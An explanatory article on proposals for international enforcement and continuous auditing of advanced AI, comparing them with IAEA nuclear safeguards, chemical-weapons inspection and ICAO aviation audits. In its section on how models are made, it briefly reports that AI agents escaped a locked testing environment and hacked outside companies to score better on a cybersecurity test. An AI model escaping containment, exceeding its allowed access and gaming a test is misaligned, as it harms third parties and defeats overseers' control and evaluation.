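# International Enforcement and Continuous Auditing of Advanced AI

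## What would international enforcement and auditing of advanced AI involve?

Proposals for international enforcement and auditing of advanced AI would have states agree on limits for the most capable AI systems, check continuously that governments and companies keep to those limits, and act against any that do not. Advanced AI, which many writers call "frontier AI", here means today's most capable general-purpose systems and their expected successors. Those successors may include artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across nearly all mental tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. As of December 2026, no worldwide body has these enforcement and auditing powers. Most proposals borrow mainly from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and from the bodies that oversee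 civil aviation.

### How developers make a model, and what an outsider could see

Developing an advanced model starts with specialised chips. A handful of firms make them, and developers install them by the tens of thousands or more in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. Outsiders can observe this stage most easily, because few factories make the chips, shipments leave paperwork, satellites photograph the data centres and utilities meter their power.

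The next step is to train the model, which begins as an enormous set of random numbers called weights. The training software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this across trillions of words. Further rounds reward the model for solving problems and for giving answers that people or other models rate highly. A run's size is usually measured by its total number of arithmetic operations, in FLOP, and some rules apply only above a set total, called a compute threshold. But from outside the building, a training run looks much like any other heavy use of the same chips, such as answering millions of customers. In the June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, judge training runs "far easier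 to conceal than missile silos".

Training produces a file containing the model's weights. Anyone with a copy can run the model on far fewer chips than training required, and a thief can copy the file without removing the original. Some developers guard the file and let customers send requests to their servers. Others publish it, and nobody can recall it afterward.

Developers use AI models internally before releasing them to customers. Favaro and Clark report that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own codebase. Incidents can also happen before release. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped a locked testing environment in July 2026 and hacked at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity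 test. An inspection limited to products on sale would not have covered that test. Developers also keep changing a model after release. They retrain it, rewrite its standing instructions and connect it to new tools, so a certificate issued in March may describe a system that no longer exists in June. Continuous audits have drawn interest because they collect and judge evidence throughout a system's life.

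### The parts of an agreement

An agreement on advanced AI needs rules, an institution and technical means of checking compliance. The rules set out what the parties may and may not do. The institution decides who inspects, who settles disputes and who may change the rules. To check compliance, inspectors rely on chip counts, power meters, computer logs and model tests. Political scientists call the rules, bodies and procedures together a regime.

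A weakness in one part limits the others. In his contribution to The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, described a trade-off between sophisticated criteria for what developers must not do and rules that are easier to enforce, such as a cap on FLOP. A ban on "AI that could deceive its overseers" describes the danger better than any cap but gives an inspector almost nothing to measure. Favaro and Clark add that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Those questions concern the rules and the institution, so better instruments will not settle them.

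Verification, audit and enforcement are also easy to confuse, but a hypothetical case shows the difference. Suppose a group of states agrees that nobody will train a model above a certain size without telling an international agency, and that every such model must pass a fixed test of whether it would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. A company called Corvane operates in one of these states, whose government has declared two Corvane data centres.

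Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party does what it agreed to do. The agency's inspectors count 22,000 chips in the two halls, while delivery records show 30,000. The missing 8,000 could be in a warehouse, or they could be hidden capacity, meaning chips running somewhere the agency does not know about. The inspectors ask the government, get a poor answer, request access and find a third data centre. Its logs record a training run above the agreed size, so the agency can now show that the state broke its promise to notify.

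An audit is an independent examination against a stated standard, here the pathogen test. Auditors run the test on the model from the third site, and the model passes. Four months later, Corvane connects it to a new research tool. Because the audit is continuous, Corvane must report the change and the auditors repeat the test. This time the model fails. The test is a separate check from the declaration of chips and buildings, since Corvane could declare every chip it owned and still have a model that failed, or hide a building that held a harmless one.

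Enforcement is whatever someone does to prevent, end or penalise a violation, and so far nobody has done any of these. The national regulator might order Corvane to disconnect the tool. Other members might halt chip sales to the country until it registers the third site. Or the members might meet, fail to agree, and do nothing, in which case the violation continues even if the inspectors have documented it accurately.

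### Why act internationally

The argument for enforcement and auditing between states, as well as within them, rests on a collective action problem. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each slow down or race. Using illustrative values, A gets 3 if it races while B slows, 2 if both slow, 1 if both race, and 0 if it slows alone. A does better by racing whatever B does (3 instead of 2 if B slows, 1 instead of 0 if B races). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by slowing. This is the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline, and it works the same way if A and B are countries.

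In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI developers signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". According to the text reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that competitive pressure keeps every company and every country from slowing on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) called their request "notably careful and slightly vague". Favaro and Clark similarly argue that one company could pause tomorrow, but that this would mostly change who is in front.

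Inspection and penalties reduce the expected payoff from cheating. Suppose that if A races in secret while B slows, A is caught with probability *p* and then suffers a loss *F*. Cheating is then worth 3 − *pF* on average, and A does better to slow down only if *pF* is greater than 1. Verification raises *p* and enforcement raises *F*. If either is zero, *pF* is zero and the agreement gives A no reason to comply.

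The dilemma may be milder than that. If A would rather slow down as long as B does too, its top two outcomes swap places, and reliable inspection might be enough without any penalty. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Anthropic claims roughly this preference, saying it expects that it would slow or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a reason for it when he wrote in his entry for the Millennium Project that winning the race brings no benefit if safety is not assured globally. But Favaro and Clark also call the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever carries on while others pause could take the lead. A company's forecast of its own restraint is also weak evidence, and negotiators would be rash to rely on it and leave the penalty *F* at zero.

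### An "IAEA for superintelligence"

The best-known proposal for an international AI inspectorate is *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They expected that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and place restrictions on deployment and levels of security. Tracking compute and energy use would make this practical. Companies could begin voluntarily, and individual countries could follow with their own laws. Models below the threshold would need no licences or audits, and the agency would focus on existential risk, leaving countries to decide issues such as what an AI may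 say. *Governance of superintelligence* also suggests a yearly limit on the growth of capability at the frontier.

OpenAI returned to the theme in June, when *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) argued for an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when needed. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, while crediting commercial competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the plan as AI labs agreeing on the limits and putting safeguards in place before each increase in capability. This would be an agreement among companies, whereas the 2023 essay proposed an international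 authority over them.

### The case against

The bluntest rejection comes from the Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, which answered Anthropic within days. Its *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union would not trust one another enough to stop, and would not open their best hardware and software to foreign inspectors. Even perfect detection would not help, because complying governments could not compel a large power that refused. On this view, *F*, as used above, is close to zero for the states that matter most. The group had earlier tried to promote a neutral international body to attribute cyberattacks, and concluded that commitment is harder to secure than technical knowledge. It adds that an effective pause would require surveillance and control of computing worldwide.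 OpenAI's founders made a similar concession in 2023, writing that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

Several other critics who contributed to the Millennium Project's 2023 collection had alternatives in mind. Yesha Sivan, an Israeli investor, wanted a dedicated US agency to lead. An anonymous member of the Russian Academy of Science expected different regions to take their own approaches, and warned that a country ahead in AI could shape "global" rules to keep others behind. Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington thought that officials who do not understand the technology would do more harm than good. Ben Goertzel, who runs the decentralised AI network SingularityNET and so has a stake in the outcome, predicted that large corporations would capture any heavy regulation. He wanted AGI to develop as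 the Internet and Linux did, open to everyone, because he expected well-meaning users to outnumber criminals.

The Internet Governance Project objects to a moratorium, which requires much more of a state than an agreement to exchange test results or admit auditors. National law can bind a developer at home, and the 2023 plan relied on it as an intermediate stage, but it does nothing about a rival abroad whose progress puts a restrained developer at a disadvantage. Whether Goertzel's bet is sound depends on the kind of harm. A well-meaning majority can plausibly contain damage that grows with the number of people who do wrong, but it offers little protection where a single user with a single copy could cause a catastrophe. A network that nobody controls also leaves inspectors with nowhere to inspect.

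### The Millennium Project study

In 2023, the Millennium Project, an international futures-research organisation, set out to collect views on how the world should govern AGI. It defined AGI more narrowly than many writers do, as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems at or above human level. Four of its questions cover much of enforcement and auditing: what enforcement powers a UN convention on AGI would need, how to reduce or prevent the use of AGI by organised crime and terrorists, how continuous audits would address values, and what disruptions could complicate enforcement.

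With money from the Future of Life Institute and the Dubai Future Foundation, the project's staff wrote 22 questions for Phase 1 and gathered the views of 55 experts and public figures from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the EU and Russia. Some gave interviews, some wrote replies, and the staff quoted others from statements already online. Contributors chose which questions to answer, and the four on enforcement and its difficulties drew few entries, with seven on powers, ten on crime and terrorism, and five each on audits and disruptions. Some of these barely address the question. Elon Musk's entry under crime and terrorism, for example, is a general remark that some regulator should oversee AI companies. A later question, on arms races, includes an answer from ChatGPT. The collection is useful for finding out which arguments exist, but it is poor evidence of what experts believe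 about audits, because only five people are included on that question and one of them replied that AGI systems should be free to develop their own values.

The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports on Phase 2, an online survey that ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The survey was a "real-time Delphi", in which participants can return as often as they like, read one another's comments and revise their own. Of the 338 people from 65 countries who signed in, 229 answered at least one question. Participants rated 41 possible requirements for governing AGI and five institutional models.

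The survey can show which ideas this group preferred, and the written comments are often more incisive than the numbers. The results can't be taken as the views of AI specialists or governments, because the project recruited participants through its own national branches and contacts. Of those who gave a gender, 76% were men. About 3% of participants were from Africa. Participants could read each other's comments before answering, so their views are not independent. The total of 229 includes everyone who answered any question, so a given percentage may be based on fewer people. The questions also assumed a design the organisers had already sketched, in which a UN agency would certify national licences, and respondents rated features of that agency.

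The report's summary recommends embedding software in every AGI for continuous real-time auditing, although only 29% of respondents rated this feature 9 or 10 out of 10. That was the lowest share among the seven features in the question. By comparison, 70% gave 9 or 10 to a means of switching off an AGI when it breaks its operating rules.

The largest gap comes from the wording of the questions about licensing and rules, which the organisers confined to nonmilitary AGI. One respondent asked how a civilian agency would control what military agencies build. Another expected AGI to emerge first from unregulated military research and concluded that no UN agency would be effective in that case.

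## What does nuclear inspection show about checking on states?

Some of the Millennium Project's respondents worried about the line between civilian and military work, which the IAEA has policed in the nuclear field since 1957. Its inspectors' authority rests mainly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, which had all tested bombs before 1967, made no such promise and open only the facilities they choose to offer. The IAEA's record therefore comes almost entirely from inspecting states that had already agreed not to have nuclear weapons.

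### From declaration to referral

A state first declares its nuclear facilities and their designs, then reports how much material each facility holds and each later change. Iran's declaration covers 22 facilities and one smaller location. The original rule let a state wait to submit a new plant's design until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. The current rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the information as soon as the government decides to build, which can give inspectors years to prepare.

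Inspectors check the reports by material accountancy. They take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what is physically there. Any gap is called "material unaccounted for". At a reactor, where the fuel comes in countable assemblies, the gap should be zero. At a plant that processes powder, liquid or gas, it almost never is, because instruments have errors and some material sticks inside the pipes. For a hypothetical plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the measurement error alone could be 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg that the IAEA estimates may be enough for a bomb.

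That 8 kg is one "significant quantity", the approximate amount at which the IAEA cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. It allows for processing losses (the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg). The IAEA also has a detection-time goal for each kind of material, which is the longest it wants a diversion to go undiscovered.

| Material | One significant quantity | Detection-time goal |
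|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Low enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The goals reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into weapon parts. The IAEA guidance reproduced in NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* pessimistically assumes that the state already has secret conversion plants and has built and tested the rest of the bomb. Even so, a month is too long for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, which the IAEA estimates a state could convert in seven to ten days. By that estimate, the state could finish before the next scheduled check.

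Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor nuclear material between visits. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since inspectors last measured its contents, and cameras record what moves. While both are intact, inspectors have "continuity of knowledge" and don't have to measure everything again. If they lose it, their old measurements do little to help them find material that has moved.

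Inspectors compare the operator's books with the state's reports, count and weigh items, measure radiation and take samples. They also wipe surfaces with cloth, because a few specks of uranium can reveal an undeclared enrichment level. Some inspections are scheduled, while others are random and come at short notice.

These methods are good at testing whether a declaration is correct and much weaker at testing whether it is complete. The Additional Protocol, a second agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997, addresses that gap. States that accept it also report on uranium mines, research and the manufacture of nuclear equipment. Inspectors may visit places with no declared nuclear material, usually at a day's notice.

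IAEA analysts then evaluate the state as a whole. They work out the plausible routes by which it could obtain one significant quantity. In an example from the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), a state diverts declared spent fuel, extracts the plutonium in secret at a declared plant, and turns it into metal at a hidden one. The analysts choose checks for each route, and compare the state's reports with the inspectors' findings and with outside information such as satellite images. If nothing points to diversion or hidden activity, and the state has an Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. The IAEA first drew this conclusion in 1999.

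When inspectors cannot resolve a problem, the IAEA's Director General takes it to the 35-state Board of Governors. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) report in *Governing dual-use technologies* that 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology and 22 to elected members. If the Board finds non-compliance, the IAEA's Statute requires it to tell all member states, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The IAEA can withdraw technical assistance, but it cannot impose fines or force entry. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, the same five states that the NPT allows to keep nuclear weapons, can veto these measures.

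### Iraq, North Korea and Syria

Through the 1980s, inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre and found its declared uranium where it should have been. Meanwhile, Iraq was using other buildings at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors never entered, to develop machines for enriching uranium, and it was building a production plant elsewhere. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. By the end of June they had photographed trucks carrying the enrichment equipment away. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also planned to seize the reactor fuel that the IAEA was checking and make a bomb from it within months.

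The IAEA had failed to detect Iraq's nuclear weapons programme because it inspected only what Iraq declared. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) date the most significant changes in safeguards to the years after 1991, and those changes led directly to the Additional Protocol. Inspectors dismantled Iraq's programme, left in 1998 and returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. His finding did not stop the United States and its allies, which had already decided to act, from invading less than two weeks later. American investigators afterwards confirmed that he had been right.

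Inspectors quickly detected a false declaration by North Korea. The country's safeguards agreement took effect in 1992, and it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. Within months, laboratory samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. The IAEA demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA's Board referred the case to the Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

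A 1994 deal with the United States froze plutonium production at the Yongbyon complex under IAEA monitoring, and the freeze lasted eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, declared its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions on the nuclear programme only after the test, and by then governments had known for fourteen years that the original declaration was false.

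Syria avoided detection by the IAEA's inspectors and then action by the Security Council. In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in the Syrian desert, that the IAEA had not known about. In April 2008 the United States published intelligence that it was a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria, which had never accepted the Additional Protocol, allowed one visit in June 2008, after clearing the site. The inspectors found processed uranium particles, and Syria refused to let them return. The IAEA did not conclude until May 2011 that the building was very likely a reactor. Its Board referred the case to the Security Council that June, but the Council did nothing, with Russia and China opposed to action.

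### Iran

An exile group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Inspectors then confirmed violations, and in 2006 the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. That pressure contributed to the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran limited its programme and accepted much closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. This is the best example among the four of detection leading to a negotiated remedy, but the deal did not last. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and stopped sending early design information.

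On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed for years to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran's stockpile included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the attacks began. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that amount, which would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. NDTV's *UN watchdog unable to verify Iran's near weapons-grade uranium stock in months* reports that the uranium could make up to 10 bombs, and describes the step from 60% to weapons-grade 90% as short.

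The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement signed in Cairo in September 2025 set out how inspections could resume, but Iran terminated it in November, on the day the Board passed a resolution about its programme. New American and Israeli attacks followed on 28 February 2026. By June, the IAEA could not state the size, composition or location of the stockpile. It had satellite pictures of vehicles at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the material, but it could not see inside. That month an interim deal between the United States and Iran raised hopes of new inspections. Tehran said visits would have to wait for a final deal, according to Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

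The Board was also slow to act. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement by the United States, Britain, France and Germany published by the UK government, acknowledges that the Board repeatedly met without making the report that its Statute required. The Board voted to make the report on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after finding Iran in breach. Twenty-three states voted in favour, eight abstained, and China, Russia and Niger voted against. Liechtenstein (2026), in *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, considered new sanctions unlikely because Russia and China can veto them.

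Little had changed by late November. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the last quarter. They had not entered any of the bombed sites since the June 2025 strikes. Iran had also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. The detection-time goal for highly enriched uranium is one month, but the IAEA has not checked this stock for about seventeen months.

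Iran says it denied inspectors access because of the American and Israeli attacks. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports this explanation from Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports a similar one from Iran's ambassador in Vienna, who objected in November that criticism of Iran reverses cause and effect. The IAEA accepts that the situation is unprecedented but holds that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement. The attacks explain why inspections stopped in June 2025, and a country under bombardment has a reason to hide its uranium, but they do not explain why Iran had left questions about undeclared sites unanswered since 2019 or why it withdrew access in 2021.

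The failures differed from case to case, and so would the remedies. Iraq before 1991, Syria before 2007 and Iran before 2002 all hid facilities that the IAEA did not find. Wider access and better intelligence might have helped. On North Korea in 1993 and Syria in 2011, the Security Council had the evidence and did not use it, a problem that cameras and seals could not fix. In Iran, military force destroyed enrichment plants and also ended the inspections that had kept track of the uranium.

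These four cases are a biased sample because they are the famous crises. More than 180 states have safeguards agreements, and most never come before the Security Council. The risk of discovery may have deterred some of them from building nuclear weapons, though nobody can count how many.

### Chemical weapons

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which the IAEA partly inspired, has a power that an AI agency might want. Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a "challenge inspection" of another at about 12 hours' notice. The accused state has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection. No member has requested one since the convention took effect in 1997. An accuser would have to reveal some of what it knows, risk embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing, and expect a challenge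 in return. The power may still deter cheating, but its record suggests that an AI agency should not wait for governments to accuse each other before inspecting.

The OPCW has the same trouble with enforcement as the IAEA. It suspended Syria's rights in 2021 over the use of chemical weapons, while Russia protected Syria from tougher measures in the Security Council. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so violations can go undetected for years. Wasil and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme with more than 50,000 staff from 1973, which came to light only when scientists defected, the first in 1989.

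### How far the analogy holds for AI

After the strikes of June 2025, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, wrote about what they meant for AI in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*. He supports such an agency and thinks computing supply chains are much easier to monitor than nuclear ones. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them, whereas nine states have nuclear weapons. This comparison is a little uneven because it counts suppliers of chips but owners of finished weapons. The dozen or so states that can enrich uranium would be a closer match for TSMC, but there would still be fewer chip suppliers to monitor.

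Chips are also easier to inventory than plutonium. They are separate objects with serial numbers, so the 8,000 missing chips in the Corvane example would be a real gap and not a measurement error. Finding out what the chips are being used for is harder and needs other methods.

A stocktake can reveal the theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the store then holds 8 kg less, but it can't reveal that someone has copied a file of model weights, because the original is still there. Weights also give off no radiation that a border guard could detect. An inspector would have to monitor the ways weights could leave a facility instead of counting what is inside, and Brundage does include checks that nobody smuggles weights out on a thumb drive. Such checks are no use for a model that its developer has already published.

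Better software causes a slower version of the same problem. The IAEA can use the same significant quantities for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change, but the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls as developers find better methods. If that requirement halved every year, a limit set at 1,000 units would have to drop to 125 within three years to catch the same models, and each cut would bring more data centres and owners under inspection. An AI agency would need authority to revise its thresholds quickly, without renegotiating a treaty each time.

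Private ownership need not prevent inspection. Companies own many of the world's reactors, and the IAEA deals with them through their governments, which sign the agreements and submit the accounts. But a national nuclear regulator usually understands a reactor about as well as its operator does, while few governments understand an advanced AI model as well as its developer does. AI developers would also have more to lose from a leak than reactor operators, because an inspector who learned how a model was trained could help a competitor build one. Wasil and colleagues cite American worries about proprietary information as one reason the United States rejected inspections for biological weapons in 2001.

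In both nuclear technology and AI, civilian and dangerous uses share equipment. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but inspectors can tell which by measuring the uranium's enrichment level. AI chips leave no such physical trace of what they were used for.

Brundage calls a related difficulty the "last mile". The IAEA could measure Iran's enrichment, but governments still disagreed over whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb. Likewise, inspectors might monitor the world's ten largest data centres and never learn that a company had switched off a critical safety feature. Governments may also have less time to respond to a violation involving AI. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a weapon, so that diplomats could respond to a violation. Brundage thinks the equivalent for AI could be months, hours or even seconds,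 and admits that nobody knows. Anything under a year would have been too short for the IAEA's Board, which took fifteen months just to send its report on Iran.

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) asks which of the IAEA's methods for evaluating states could work on AI, leaving aside whether to found an agency. She assesses 24 methods for technical difficulty, need for international cooperation, political support and time required. Twice a day, the IAEA collects news, research papers and other open sources in a database, tagged by country and facility. Krawec considers a public version for AI the most promising candidate, and independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reports from developers rank in the middle. Itemised lists of the hardware in each data centre rank low because nobody yet has the power to demand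 them.

These ratings measure how easily someone could start using each tool, not how well it would catch a cheat. A developer with something to hide can keep it out of newspapers and voluntary reports, so the tool that Krawec ranks low may matter most. Her advice to combine separate streams of information is sounder. Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration by comparing it with samples.

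Sceptics think that even good tools would arrive too late. Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru, in *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), that an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely and that verifying a comprehensive ban is practically impossible. He argues that AI spreads quickly, has vast numbers of users, can be built into countless other systems and has both civilian and military uses, and that states may keep their most advanced work secret. His argument is persuasive for models already in wide circulation, but weaker for the training of the largest new ones, which still requires data centres that satellites can see. However, today's frontier model becomes cheaper to reproduce each year, so inspectors could expect to control any given capability only temporarily.

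*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) argues that an agreement need only hold back advanced AI until researchers learn how to control it. Wasil suggests that a joint international laboratory might have 10, 30 or 50 years to do this. Those figures look optimistic if software keeps lowering the cost of competing with the laboratory, although the eight-year freeze at Yongbyon shows that even a deal that eventually fails can delay a programme for years. Wasil also warns that enforcement depends on the great powers, any of which can change its mind, as the United States did over Iran in 2018.

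AI inspections would have to cover the great powers, since the United States and China lead the field. The NPT has never required either country to open all its nuclear facilities, so a closer precedent is the START series of treaties, in which the United States and Russia limited their long-range nuclear weapons and inspected each other. Under the first treaty, inspectors kept a round-the-clock presence at certain sites in the other country and could check any vehicle large enough to hide a missile. Russia halted inspections under the last treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, citing Western support for Ukraine. That treaty expired in February 2026.

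## What does civil aviation show about auditing states and companies?

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits states, which in turn audit their own airlines, airports and aircraft manufacturers. While nuclear inspectors look for governments that cheat, ICAO mostly deals with governments that want safe flights but lack the laws, staff or money to supervise them properly. ICAO does not certify aircraft or license pilots, and it cannot ground an airline. When a state supervises its airlines badly, other countries can penalize it by refusing to let those airlines in.

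### Common rules and recognised certificates

Fifty-two governments negotiated the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, in about a month at the end of 1944. It applies only to civil aircraft, not to those in military, customs or police service. Most of the technical rules are in annexes, which ICAO's 36-state Council can amend by a two-thirds vote unless a majority of members object. This lets ICAO update its rules without renegotiating the treaty, although a new standard takes about two years. An AI agency would also need to be able to update its compute thresholds without renegotiating its treaty.

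The annexes contain standards, which states must follow, and recommended practices, which they should follow. The annex on safety management, for example, requires states to give their inspectors guidance on conflicts of interest, but only recommends paying inspectors well enough to stay.

A state that cannot comply with a standard can file a "difference", a notice to ICAO of how its own rules depart from the standard. This keeps poorer states in the system and warns everyone else. It works only if governments know where they fall short, and ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* finds that just over 60% of audited states have an effective system for identifying and reporting differences. A state with no differences on file may therefore not have checked its rules against the standards.

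ICAO members must recognise another country's certificates and licences as valid if that country's requirements for aircraft and crew meet ICAO's minimum standards. Without that rule, an airline flying to 40 countries might need 40 approvals for the same aircraft. But the rule also makes passengers in one country depend on the competence of regulators in another, and ICAO had no regular way to check those regulators for its first half-century.

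### From periodic audits to continuous monitoring

ICAO's members agreed to a system of audits in 1997, and the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme began in 1999. From 2005 to 2010, ICAO carried out about 40 audits a year and required every member state to host at least one during the six-year cycle. *A New Approach* (Donoghue, 2010) explained that the cycle was expensive and treated all countries alike. A state with a strong regulator was audited on the same schedule as one with hardly any inspectors, and either could change a great deal before its next audit.

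In January 2013 ICAO switched to a Continuous Monitoring Approach. States now keep their records and plans for correcting problems on an online platform. ICAO can demand information from a state between visits, and it chooses which states to audit based on their past results, their air traffic volume and how quickly they are fixing known problems.

ICAO receives information about states continuously but inspects them only occasionally. Its *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly* (2025) counts 15 safety audits and six missions to validate corrections that year. At 15 audits a year, ICAO would need nearly 13 years to visit every member once. Six states, including Somalia and Yemen, have never had an audit, and ICAO has audited Afghanistan and Iraq only on paper. States can also ask for delays, and they postponed ten activities in the safety programme between 2022 and 2024. ICAO (2025)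 complains that late requests often force it to cancel planned audits because no other state has time to prepare.

Auditors assess eight "critical elements" of a state's oversight. Up to 2024, they used a list of 790 questions, each tied to one element. The table gives the average score for the 159 states that have taken part in continuous monitoring.

| Critical element | What the state needs | 2014 | 2024 |
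|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access and powers | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules that match ICAO's standards | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. State system | An authority with enough staff and money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| 4. Qualified personnel | Trained inspectors and other technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, equipment and safety information | 63.8% | 71.7% |
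| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks before anyone may fly or operate | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| 7. Surveillance | Continued checks on those it has approved | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Timely correction of problems, by force of law if necessary | 55.1% | 57.1% |

The scores measure "effective implementation", the share of applicable questions on which the auditors are satisfied. A small country that makes no aircraft might have 700 applicable questions. If the auditors are satisfied on 483 of them, it scores 69%. That is also the latest world average ICAO has published, for 2025. Every question counts equally, so a gap in a regulation can lower a state's score as much as a gap in its inspections. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safe operation.

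Between 2014 and 2024, states improved by an average of 9.6 percentage points on the first five elements, which cover setting up a regulator, but by only 3.7 points on the last three, which cover its operation. They improved least at fixing known problems. The same pattern might appear in an AI audit programme, with governments passing model laws and appointing officials well before anyone orders a developer to stop.

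When auditors find a deficiency, the state has to correct it and ICAO has to verify the evidence before the state's score goes up. ICAO can check some corrections, such as a new law, from its headquarters, while others need a visit. Scores can also fall later, which a one-off certificate would not show. In 89 repeat audits over the decade, the score rose in 50, by about 21 points on average, and fell in 39, by about 15 points.

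The most serious finding is a "significant safety concern", a deficiency that poses an immediate risk. At the end of 2024, nine were unresolved in six countries: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. One dated from 2018. ICAO found one new concern in 2025.

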